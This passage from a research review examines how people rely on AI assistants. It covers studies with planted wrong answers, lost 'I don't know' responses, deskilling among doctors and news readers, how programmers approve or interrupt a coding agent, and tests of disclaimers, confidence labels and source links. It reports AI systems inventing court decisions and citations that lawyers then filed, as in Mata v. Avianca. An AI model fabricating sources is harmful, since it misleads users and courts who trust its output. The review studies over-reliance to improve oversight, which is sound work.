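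Some people did respond to the wrong answers. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the passage for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceiving. With longer videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%. This is a small response to an assistant that had gone from helpful to wrong more than 90% of the time. Confidence hardly differed between the groups and averaged about 4.5 out of 5.

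The two helpful rounds gave people a reason to trust the assistant, so we can't tell from the results how people would treat one that had been unreliable from the start. The results are closer to what might happen when an update makes a good assistant worse. People also checked less over time. Between the first round and the third, the share of answers for which people only watched the passage fell by 10 percentage points for short videos and 6 for longer ones, while the share for which they only asked the assistant rose by 15 points for short videos and 17 for longer ones.

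### Who looks up a chatbot's answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let people check answers anywhere on the web, whereas the video experiment put the evidence on the same screen. Their 199 participants answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was wrong half the time. Participants could click a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

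Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 never visited one. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked, which isn't surprising because the researchers had made its right and wrong answers look alike. People were more likely to check if they trusted chatbots less or thought the question would be hard for the chatbot.

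Trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out in the combined results, so overall accuracy was misleading here too, because trust appeared to make no difference.

The logs also didn't reliably show who caught the errors. People who consulted other AI tools were significantly more accurate, but mainly when the chatbot had been right, and people who visited more ordinary websites were not significantly more accurate. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which search results conflict, so a search could easily lead to another wrong answer. People may also have searched most when they were already struggling. Counting searches as successful checks would therefore have overstated how well people were protected.

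Rejecting a wrong answer is also different from finding the right one. When a chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its style was warm, including emojis, than if it was neutral, but their accuracy on those questions was not significantly lower. The questions had four options, so some people who rejected the neutral chatbot's answer presumably picked another wrong one. Whether agreement or accuracy is the more useful measure for safety depends on the task. Rejecting a wrong dose avoids the harm if the person then asks a pharmacist, but not if they guess.

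These participants probably checked more than most people do. They had a search button in front of them, knew the extension was recording their browsing, and received £0.10 for each correct answer.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A user who doubts an answer can also abstain. A study that counts only right answers scores abstaining the same as a wrong answer, though a wrong answer usually does more harm.

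*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that few people would remember and that a language model would probably invent. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

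Without AI or payment for accuracy, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. When they could ask the AI, they declined only 1% to 6%. The result was much the same when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Across the experiments that scored correctness, people who weren't paid for accuracy got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. One experiment also measured their confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

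The AI's advice therefore led people to replace some correct answers with wrong ones, and many harmless "I don't know" answers with errors. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. When the researchers tried several leading models, these were often right on every question except the hardest, so someone used to them could reasonably have expected a good answer. The experiments show how people respond to an unexpectedly bad assistant. Nobody has yet shown whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

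### Does a better assistant make people try less?

Unlike these experiments, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* compared people whose assistant made errors often with people whose assistant made them only occasionally. The participants were 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

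Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with an AI whose recommendations were right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was and let them practise with feedback. They earned their normal hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click on each section to see an applicant's details, so the website could record their clicks and their time.

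Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed more of its recommendations than those with the 75% accurate AI. They also spent less time and used fewer clicks on each application, though the difference in time was clearer. A more accurate assistant reduced effort, at least when people knew how accurate it was.

The evidence that it made their decisions worse is much weaker. Recruiters with the 75% AI did significantly better on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not on the decisions alone. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. A one-point difference between two groups of about 40 people could easily be due to chance.

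Still, the recruiters gained nothing from the better AI. If we measure harm by wrong decisions, f was about −1. Under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance, although this case is often used as an example of over-reliance. A recruiter who followed every recommendation from the better AI would have been right 85% of the time. Recruiters who had it were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have rejected at least ten correct recommendations per hundred applications. Recruiters with the worse AI did about as well as it would have done alone, so their good and bad rejections roughly cancelled out. Putting in less effort may have made recruiters with the better AI worse at judging when to overrule it.

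Collins also objects to how Dell'Acqua described the two systems. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have affected them more than the numbers did. A real announcement would also combine praise with figures, but an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of accuracy alone has to use the same wording for both systems.

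The newer experiments support a weaker version of the same conclusion. People in the video study checked somewhat more when the assistant went from good to nearly always wrong, which suggests that errors prompt people to put in more effort. But they may not even notice a much smaller change, such as a drop in errors from 10% to 4%.

### Do paid volunteers have a reason to check?

Researchers had recruited most of these participants online for a short task. A wrong answer had no consequences they cared about, and checking took time they could have spent on other paid work. They may also have assumed that researchers would give them a tool that worked. If so, people would accept fewer errors when the outcome matters than they did in these experiments.

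In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people $0.20 and entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. Those people rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The objection is partly right, but even with payment and feedback, people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of the puzzles they did without it.

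We can't tell how much of this improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. Users of real assistants seldom get feedback so quickly. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback. In three of their experiments, some people gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows one of these experiments, with 843 people and a reminder of the payment rule at every question. The share of wrong answers is what remains after the other two shares.

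| | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Payment made people with AI ask for its advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and reduced their wrong answers by 11 points. But they still gave more than twice as many wrong answers as people who were paid but had no AI. Under the payment rule, they lost about six cents per question on average, though they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

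Ten cents is still very little, and payment couldn't help people remember the colour of a turtle. Anyone willing to make the effort could solve the puzzles, though, which may be another reason incentives had more effect there. The AEA RCT Registry lists a newer trial of payment and time limits, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), which may help settle the question.

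Payment also can't reproduce the risk of harming a patient or losing a job. But many real users have no more reason to check than these volunteers did. The experiments are probably a fair guide to how someone settles a trivia question at home, but a poor guide to how a pharmacist checks an answer their licence depends on. Even professional recruiters working for a bonus put in less effort when they had a better AI.

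### When not checking is reasonable

Checking an answer is worthwhile only if the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes. The expected benefit is the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check would reveal the error, multiplied by the harm that accepting the error would cause.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches every error, and an error the user accepts takes 30 minutes to repair. If 10% of answers are wrong, checking an answer avoids three minutes of repairs on average, so the user should check them all. If a fix reduces the errors to 4%, checking avoids only 1.2 minutes of repairs, and the user should stop. Over a hundred answers, they used to spend 200 minutes on checks and accept no errors. Now they accept four errors and spend 120 minutes on repairs, which saves them 80 minutes overall.

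By the same logic, people in Dell'Acqua's mathematical model make an effort only when the chance that the AI's advice will mislead them outweighs the burden of that effort. A more accurate AI can therefore lead to less accurate decisions, even though nobody is being lazy or foolish. Shaw and Nave likewise write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system that is usually right may be the best policy.

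The calculation changes if the errors also affect other people. If each of the four errors also takes an hour of other people's time, the user saves 80 minutes by not checking, but other people lose 240. Not checking is then reasonable for the user but bad overall. A safety evaluation has to count the losses to other people, but it shouldn't describe every user who stops checking as careless.

Researchers can distinguish careless users from those who weigh effort against risk by varying how much effort a check takes and how much harm an error does. Users who weigh the two should check more when checking is easier or the stakes are higher. The experiments show signs of this. People skipped the relevant passage more often in long videos than in short ones, and they rejected more wrong answers when given money and feedback as encouragement. People who looked up all six of a chatbot's answers,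 or none, seem less responsive, but someone who thinks every answer is equally likely to be wrong and equally important has no reason to treat them differently.

Confidence also helps explain why people skip checks. People who skip a check because it isn't worth the time should still know that their answer might be wrong. In the film experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and no payment were right 10% of the time but rated their confidence at 76 out of 100. They had badly underestimated the risk, perhaps because the assistants they normally used were better, so they weren't knowingly accepting a large risk to save effort. Asking participants to estimate the assistant's error rate before they decide whether to check would distinguish this mistake from carelessness and from a reasonable choice to skip the check.

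## Following behaviour over months and in real work

Most experiments with planted errors last a single session, but the effect of a fix depends on habits that users form over months. Users learn what the assistant can do and may get better at spotting its mistakes. They may also check less if they keep finding no errors, much as some drivers of partly automated cars became less attentive over a month. Someone who checks five answers a week will find an error about every two weeks if 10% of the answers are wrong, every five weeks if 4% are, and every 20 weeks if 1% are. Researchers can't learn from a one-hour laboratory session how people behave after checking for 20 weeks without finding an error.

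Skills that people no longer practise may also weaken. Suppose a user checks every answer and catches 90% of the errors. If they start checking only half the answers, and catch only 80% of the errors in those, they will catch 40% overall. A reminder might get them to check every answer again without restoring their skill at spotting errors. People also bring different tasks to an assistant as they get used to it, so a later error may do more harm than an earlier one.

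In longer studies, some people stop using the assistant, which can look like a change in behaviour. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant, and 20 never check its answers while 80 always do. If 50 of the careful users quit because they find checking tedious, the share of users who never check rises from 20% to 40%, although none of the remaining users has changed. Researchers therefore need to follow the same people over time and find out what happened to those who left.

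### A month of judging the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real. The researchers, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, presented the study at CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, but 28 dropped out and ten failed attention checks, which left 67.

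Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they first judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. After the discussion, they judged those items again, and then judged new ones without the chatbot.

The chatbot raised accuracy on the items people discussed with it by an average of 21 percentage points. But over the month, accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of the decline was in spotting fake news.

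Both figures behind the fall come from items that people judged just after using the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the fall as a comparison with performance "before the study started". Items judged at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because two weeks had passed since the previous session. Accuracy on those items fell by 6.8 points over the month, though the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about two. Rani and colleagues infer that participants partly recovered between sessions, and that fatigue or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot explains at least some of the steeper fall measured just after chatbot use.

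The study had no comparison group that judged news without a chatbot. People may have grown bored by the third session, or the last items may have been harder. The researchers also removed six of their original 55 items because the chatbot got them wrong. Participants therefore had little chance to see it make a mistake, and the study can't show whether they would have caught one.

The researchers also sorted participants into five groups by comparing what each wrote about the chatbot in the first and last sessions. They classed 14 people (21%) as drifting from their own judgement towards passive acceptance of the chatbot's. Another 18 (27%) began as sceptics but came to feel the chatbot was teaching them to spot fakes. According to Rani and colleagues, these 18 were getting worse while they felt they were getting better. But the paper reports accuracy only for all participants together,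 so some of the 18 may have improved. The paper also defines the groups loosely, using one person's remark about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism. Still, participants as a group showed no improvement, so an evaluator who only asked people whether they were learning would have got too favourable an answer.

### Colonoscopies without AI

Loss of skill is a more serious concern in medicine, where a doctor may have to find what the AI misses or work without it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors find growths in the bowel. From then on, doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date.

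The researchers compared only the colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5. The study measured how often doctors found adenomas, most of which never become cancerous, although MIT News describes the doctors as having become worse at detecting cancer.

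This was an observational study with no comparison group of centres that hadn't adopted AI. Anything else that changed over those months, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients, could have contributed to the fall. Nobody knows how many adenomas the patients really had. The study also doesn't show whether doctors had lost some skill or were looking less carefully because they had got used to having help. Doctors who had lost skill would need practice, but those who were looking less carefully might improve as soon as someone told them the results.

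Even if AI caused the whole fall, patients could still be better off overall. Suppose doctors used to find adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients, and now find them in 34 with AI and 22 without it. If they use AI for half of their patients, they will find adenomas in 28 of every 100 on average, the same as before, so patients will be better off overall only if doctors use it for more than half. The figure of 34 is invented, and any real evaluation would need the actual detection rate with AI and the share of examinations done with it.

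### What programmers approve and interrupt

Companies that run AI assistants can follow far more people than a laboratory can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

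Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

Many experienced users no longer check each action before it happens, which may mean they have become less careful. Anthropic instead favours the explanation that they have moved their attention to where it is more useful. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

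Later evidence suggests that asking users to approve each action catches few dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

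If people who approve every action catch 14 dangerous commands in 100, experienced users who turn approvals off need to catch only 14 by watching the agent to be no worse off. The real figure for new users may be higher, though, because the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to protect. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, which gave it an interest in finding that manual approval works badly.

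Users are more critical when the agent shows them a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of those plans. This fits the idea that people supervise selectively, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake.

Users don't always interrupt an agent because they've caught an error, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

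The table below shows why the number of interruptions isn't enough to tell which reading is right. It assumes that, for both new and experienced users, 32% of interruptions are corrections and each correction stops one serious mistake. The numbers of mistakes are invented.

| In 1,000 turns | New users | Experienced users, equally hard tasks | Experienced users, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 50 | 90 | 90 |
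| Corrections | 16 | 29 | 29 |
| Serious mistakes by the agent | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Mistakes that no interruption stops | 24 | 11 | 71 |

New users would also catch some of their 24 remaining mistakes when the agent asked for permission. If the tasks are equally hard, experienced users probably supervise the agent better. If experienced users take on harder tasks, they miss about three times as many mistakes, even though they interrupt as often as in the middle column.

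To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know about the mistakes that users missed. They could ask independent programmers to look for serious faults in finished work from users with different amounts of experience, without telling the programmers who had supervised the agent. They would then trace each fault back through the session to see whether the user had a chance to stop it. They would also need to record the mistakes that users did stop by refusing permission, interrupting or correcting the work afterwards. Researchers could then judge how well users supervised from the share of serious mistakes they caught, and how much harm remained from the number that got through.

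### Experienced users may have been different from the start

The rise in automatic approval may also have little to do with experience. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These people probably used the agent for their jobs, and many may have approved everything automatically from the first week. As in the example of the 100 users, a different mix of people at higher session counts could produce much of the trend. Comparing the same people's tenth and 750th sessions would show how much they had changed.

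Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Some new users may have wanted automatic approval all along but taken a while to switch it on, since the agent asked for permission by default. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which require more input from them.

The same analysis suggests that users don't adapt all at once when a new model comes out. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across several model releases, perhaps because users were gradually building trust and trying more ambitious work. An evaluator who compared the weeks just before and after a release would have missed most of this change. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, which is another sign of how much these figures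 depend on who is using the product.

Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions could have fallen because a better agent needs fewer corrections or because staff were missing more mistakes, so the fall alone doesn't show that staff became careless.

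Repeating the February analysis won't by itself show how users have adapted since. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans to a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. If fewer people now approve actions by hand, the new default is much of the reason.

### Expertise and more serious work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, which is different from how much they had used the assistant. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who couldn't program could count as an expert if they knew exactly what a script had to check.

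Experts left the agent to do more between instructions, with 12 actions per instruction compared with about five for novices, but their sessions also went better. About 15% of novices' sessions succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still met that standard, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

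These results make it more plausible that people who supervise an agent loosely can supervise it well. But they are partly circular, because the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the work afterwards. If a program passed its tests but contained a serious error that nobody had noticed, the session would still count as a success, so the success rate could rise even if undetected errors became more common.

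Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. Users were therefore trusting the agent with more valuable work, some of it harder to check.

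Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a Stanford laboratory's study of how people used Claude in April and May 2026. More than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people directed the work, and they usually adapted the output. This shows that they were involved, but someone can rewrite every sentence of a legal letter without noticing that it relies on the wrong law. The study also covers only two months, so it can't show whether people were becoming more or less careful.

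### Invented cases in court

Court records show, over a longer period, how professionals deal with a known flaw. In June 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When their opponents and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, became a standard warning to lawyers.

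*AI Hallucination Cases*, by Charlotin, is a public database of similar cases from around the world. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Charlotin had identified 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The true number of filings with invented material must be higher, because the database can't include fakes that nobody noticed.

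The flaw has persisted but may now be declining. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. Earlier in the year, Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* quoted him as saying the number had levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter, but his first-quarter count is now well above that. Courts also take time to rule, so the latest decisions may concern briefs that lawyers wrote with older models.

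404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects the reasons lawyers gave to courts. Most often, they blamed an assistant or someone else they had hired to draft the document. An Indiana lawyer who had three days to file a brief said there had been no time to review a paralegal's draft carefully. A California lawyer, whom an appeals court fined $10,000, said he hadn't known that AI often invents legal sources. A Louisiana lawyer had checked the citations with a research tool, but later learned that the tool also used AI.

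One lawyer in Washington, DC, had started using an AI research product the previous summer and had ignored its warning to double-check citations. The lawyer told the court, "I have never had a problem or issue using this tool". We would expect this if people stop checking after a long run without visible errors. But all of these lawyers were explaining themselves to judges who could punish them, so they had good reason to present their mistakes as innocent.

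Even being caught doesn't always change users' behaviour. Scientific American describes a lawyer in Alabama who promised a court not to cite invented cases again, then cited another in the next sentence. People who write about AI can make similar mistakes, and Axios mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job after publishing invented quotes in a story about an AI agent.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases involving lawyers, taken from Charlotin's database up to October 2025. About 90% of the firms had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were lawyers working alone. Such lawyers often have heavy workloads and little support, but we can't say that they make this mistake more often, because small firms make up much of the profession and we don't know how many of them use AI. The database also contained 160 American cases involving people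 representing themselves. Many of them may never have heard of the flaw, so the total number of cases isn't a count of people who knew about it and carried on anyway.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in science, where invented references were especially common in papers by small teams and early-career authors. These authors may have had fewer colleagues to check their work, or may have used AI more. Court filings differ from scientific papers because the other side has a strong reason to look up every citation. Even so, some lawyers apparently expected nobody to look, or didn't think about it.

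Charlotin doesn't consider the number of cases large, "all things considered". Whether it is large depends on how many filings lawyers and litigants now prepare with AI, which the database can't show. We can't calculate f for the same reason. Cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If better models would have reduced them by 50% with use and checking unchanged, then greater use or less careful checking offset much of the improvement, and f was about −0.6. If better models would have reduced them by only 10%, people probably became more careful or used AI less, and f was about 0.9. To find out which estimate is closer, researchers would need to sample AI-assisted drafts from before and after the models improved and count the invented citations in each draft before anyone had checked it.

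## Testing whether warnings and design changes help

Lawyers were still filing invented citations three years after *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous, so publicity alone doesn't get everyone to check. Developers and employers can try other countermeasures, such as a line of small print under each answer or software that makes people attempt a question before seeing the assistant's answer. A countermeasure works if it increases the number of wrong answers users reject by more than it increases the number of right answers they reject.

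Some countermeasures just make users more suspicious of everything the assistant says. Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 questions, and the assistant is right on 80 of them and the user on 20. The user follows the assistant 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, and ends up with 74 right answers. After a warning, the user follows it 80% of the time, still regardless of whether it is right. They keep two more of their own right answers but reject eight more of the assistant's, so they end up with 68. If each had been right on 50, the user would have had 50 right answers both before and after the warning.

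In both cases, the user rejected 20% of wrong answers, up from 10%, so the warning would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. In the first case, it would be a success only if accepting a wrong answer did far more harm than rejecting a right one.

### Three countermeasures compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three countermeasures on 400 people. Each person attempted two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was right about half the time on the logic questions. One group saw the plain advice, and the other three each saw a different countermeasure: a reminder to verify the advice, uncertain words highlighted in red, or an argument that didn't state its answer.

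The table shows the results for logic questions where the person's first answer differed from the advice. A good decision means following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. The last two columns apply the measured rates to 100 disagreements.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Good decisions if half the advice is right | Good decisions if 80% of the advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
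| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55 | 62 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 64 | 68 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57 | 54 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both appear to help when half the advice is right, but appear worse than doing nothing when 80% is right. The last column is only a rough guide, because people might behave differently with a more accurate assistant. Still, in experiments with planted errors, the assistant is usually wrong far more often than real assistants are, so these experiments tend to overrate any countermeasure that makes people more suspicious.

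The reminder did best, but the evidence for it is weak. Bo and colleagues compared how often people followed right advice with how often they followed wrong advice. The reminder significantly improved this ratio on the logic questions but not on the jars. This was the only significant result in twelve such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. The groups' final answers didn't differ significantly in accuracy on either task.

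Answering alone first may also have made everyone more careful, leaving less room for the countermeasures to help. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested a ChatGPT-style warning on 419 people and avoided even asking them whether they knew the answers, because the question might have made both groups think harder about accuracy.

### General disclaimers

General disclaimers, which remind users that any answer may be wrong, are easy to add and quick to read. In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that these warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the countermeasures they examined. In one experiment they describe, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice.

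A warning can also change people's opinions without protecting them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people who read a misleading article written by AI. Warning them beforehand about AI-generated information reduced their general trust in it, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the specific false claims did help, but that requires knowing which claims are false.

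A disclaimer doesn't tell users which answers to check. If four answers in 100 are wrong, a user who takes the disclaimer seriously has to check all 100 to find them, and may reasonably stop after a few dozen checks that find nothing. Bo and colleagues suspect that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes, and that disclaimers work best for new or occasional users. Their experiment took about ten minutes, so it couldn't test this.

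### Warnings about particular tasks

Warning users about a specific weakness shows them where to focus their effort. In a study described by Scientific American, Vu and colleagues at Boston University warned some students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. All the students then used it for both kinds of task. Those who had been warned were significantly more likely to check its summaries, but the warning had no significant effect on the rate at which they checked its mathematics, which remained low.

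Some participants said they already trusted AI to do mathematics, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a real deadline. Vu concluded that "competing pressures" and trust in the AI's ability at certain tasks had overridden the warning. Participants who had often seen an assistant get mathematics right may have had good reason to doubt it. Developers would therefore need to revise such warnings whenever an update changes where the assistant makes errors, or users will learn to ignore them.

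More checking also doesn't prove that people caught more errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped people spot errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. But someone has to find a pattern in the failures before describing it, which is impossible if the errors are random.

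### Expressions of uncertainty

An assistant can also indicate how sure it is of each answer, with a label, a percentage or a phrase such as "I can't confirm this". Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

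On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low confidence at 3.62. They rated correct answers above incorrect ones by almost exactly the same amount, so a misleading label could cancel out their slight ability to tell the two apart. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence label, learning that the answer was wrong lowered trust by an average of 1.4 points, far more than any label had changed opinions, and the type of label no longer made a significant difference. Participants were only rating a screenshot, so the results don't show whether anyone would have acted on the answer.

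People also disagree about what an AI's stated confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who variously interpreted 85% confidence as the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or how much of it came from the cited source. One woman thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. A label meant to show users what to check could lead someone like her to check less.

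Expressions of uncertainty can help only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, but can distinguish right answers from wrong ones better when the model's explanations convey its uncertainty (described in UC Irvine, 2025). Suppose four answers in 100 are wrong, and an assistant marks 15 as uncertain, including three of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 15 will find three errors, instead of the four they would find by checking all 100. However, the fourth error may now be more convincing because it is unmarked.

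Bo and colleagues tested less informative highlighting. It coloured words the model had given a low probability, but a word can have a low probability because several others would fit equally well. People who saw the highlighting took longer over the advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful than people who saw the plain version.

### Source links

Source links make answers easier to check, but users can also treat the links as a substitute for checking. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random. They reported less trust when they checked the citations.

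*AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes interviews with 20 people who use AI to follow the news. They looked for familiar names such as CNN among the citations, often without opening the links. Some called this "a transitive property", meaning that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an AI that cited it. The interviewees knew the answers were imperfect but thought the convenience was worth it.

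Sources can nevertheless meet the standard for a countermeasure. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. By contrast, Blanchard and colleagues note that explanations without sources can increase reliance on both. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without giving the user a source to check it against. The benefit of sources presumably disappears if the links are broken or irrelevant.

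Reading the sources doesn't always protect people either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an assistant's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

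| | At least one source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right: adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, assistant wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one source, the assistant was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But the physicians caught few of the errors that seemed to have support. Chanda and colleagues didn't test the same answers without sources, so we can't tell whether the sources misled the physicians or whether they would have believed the wrong answers anyway.

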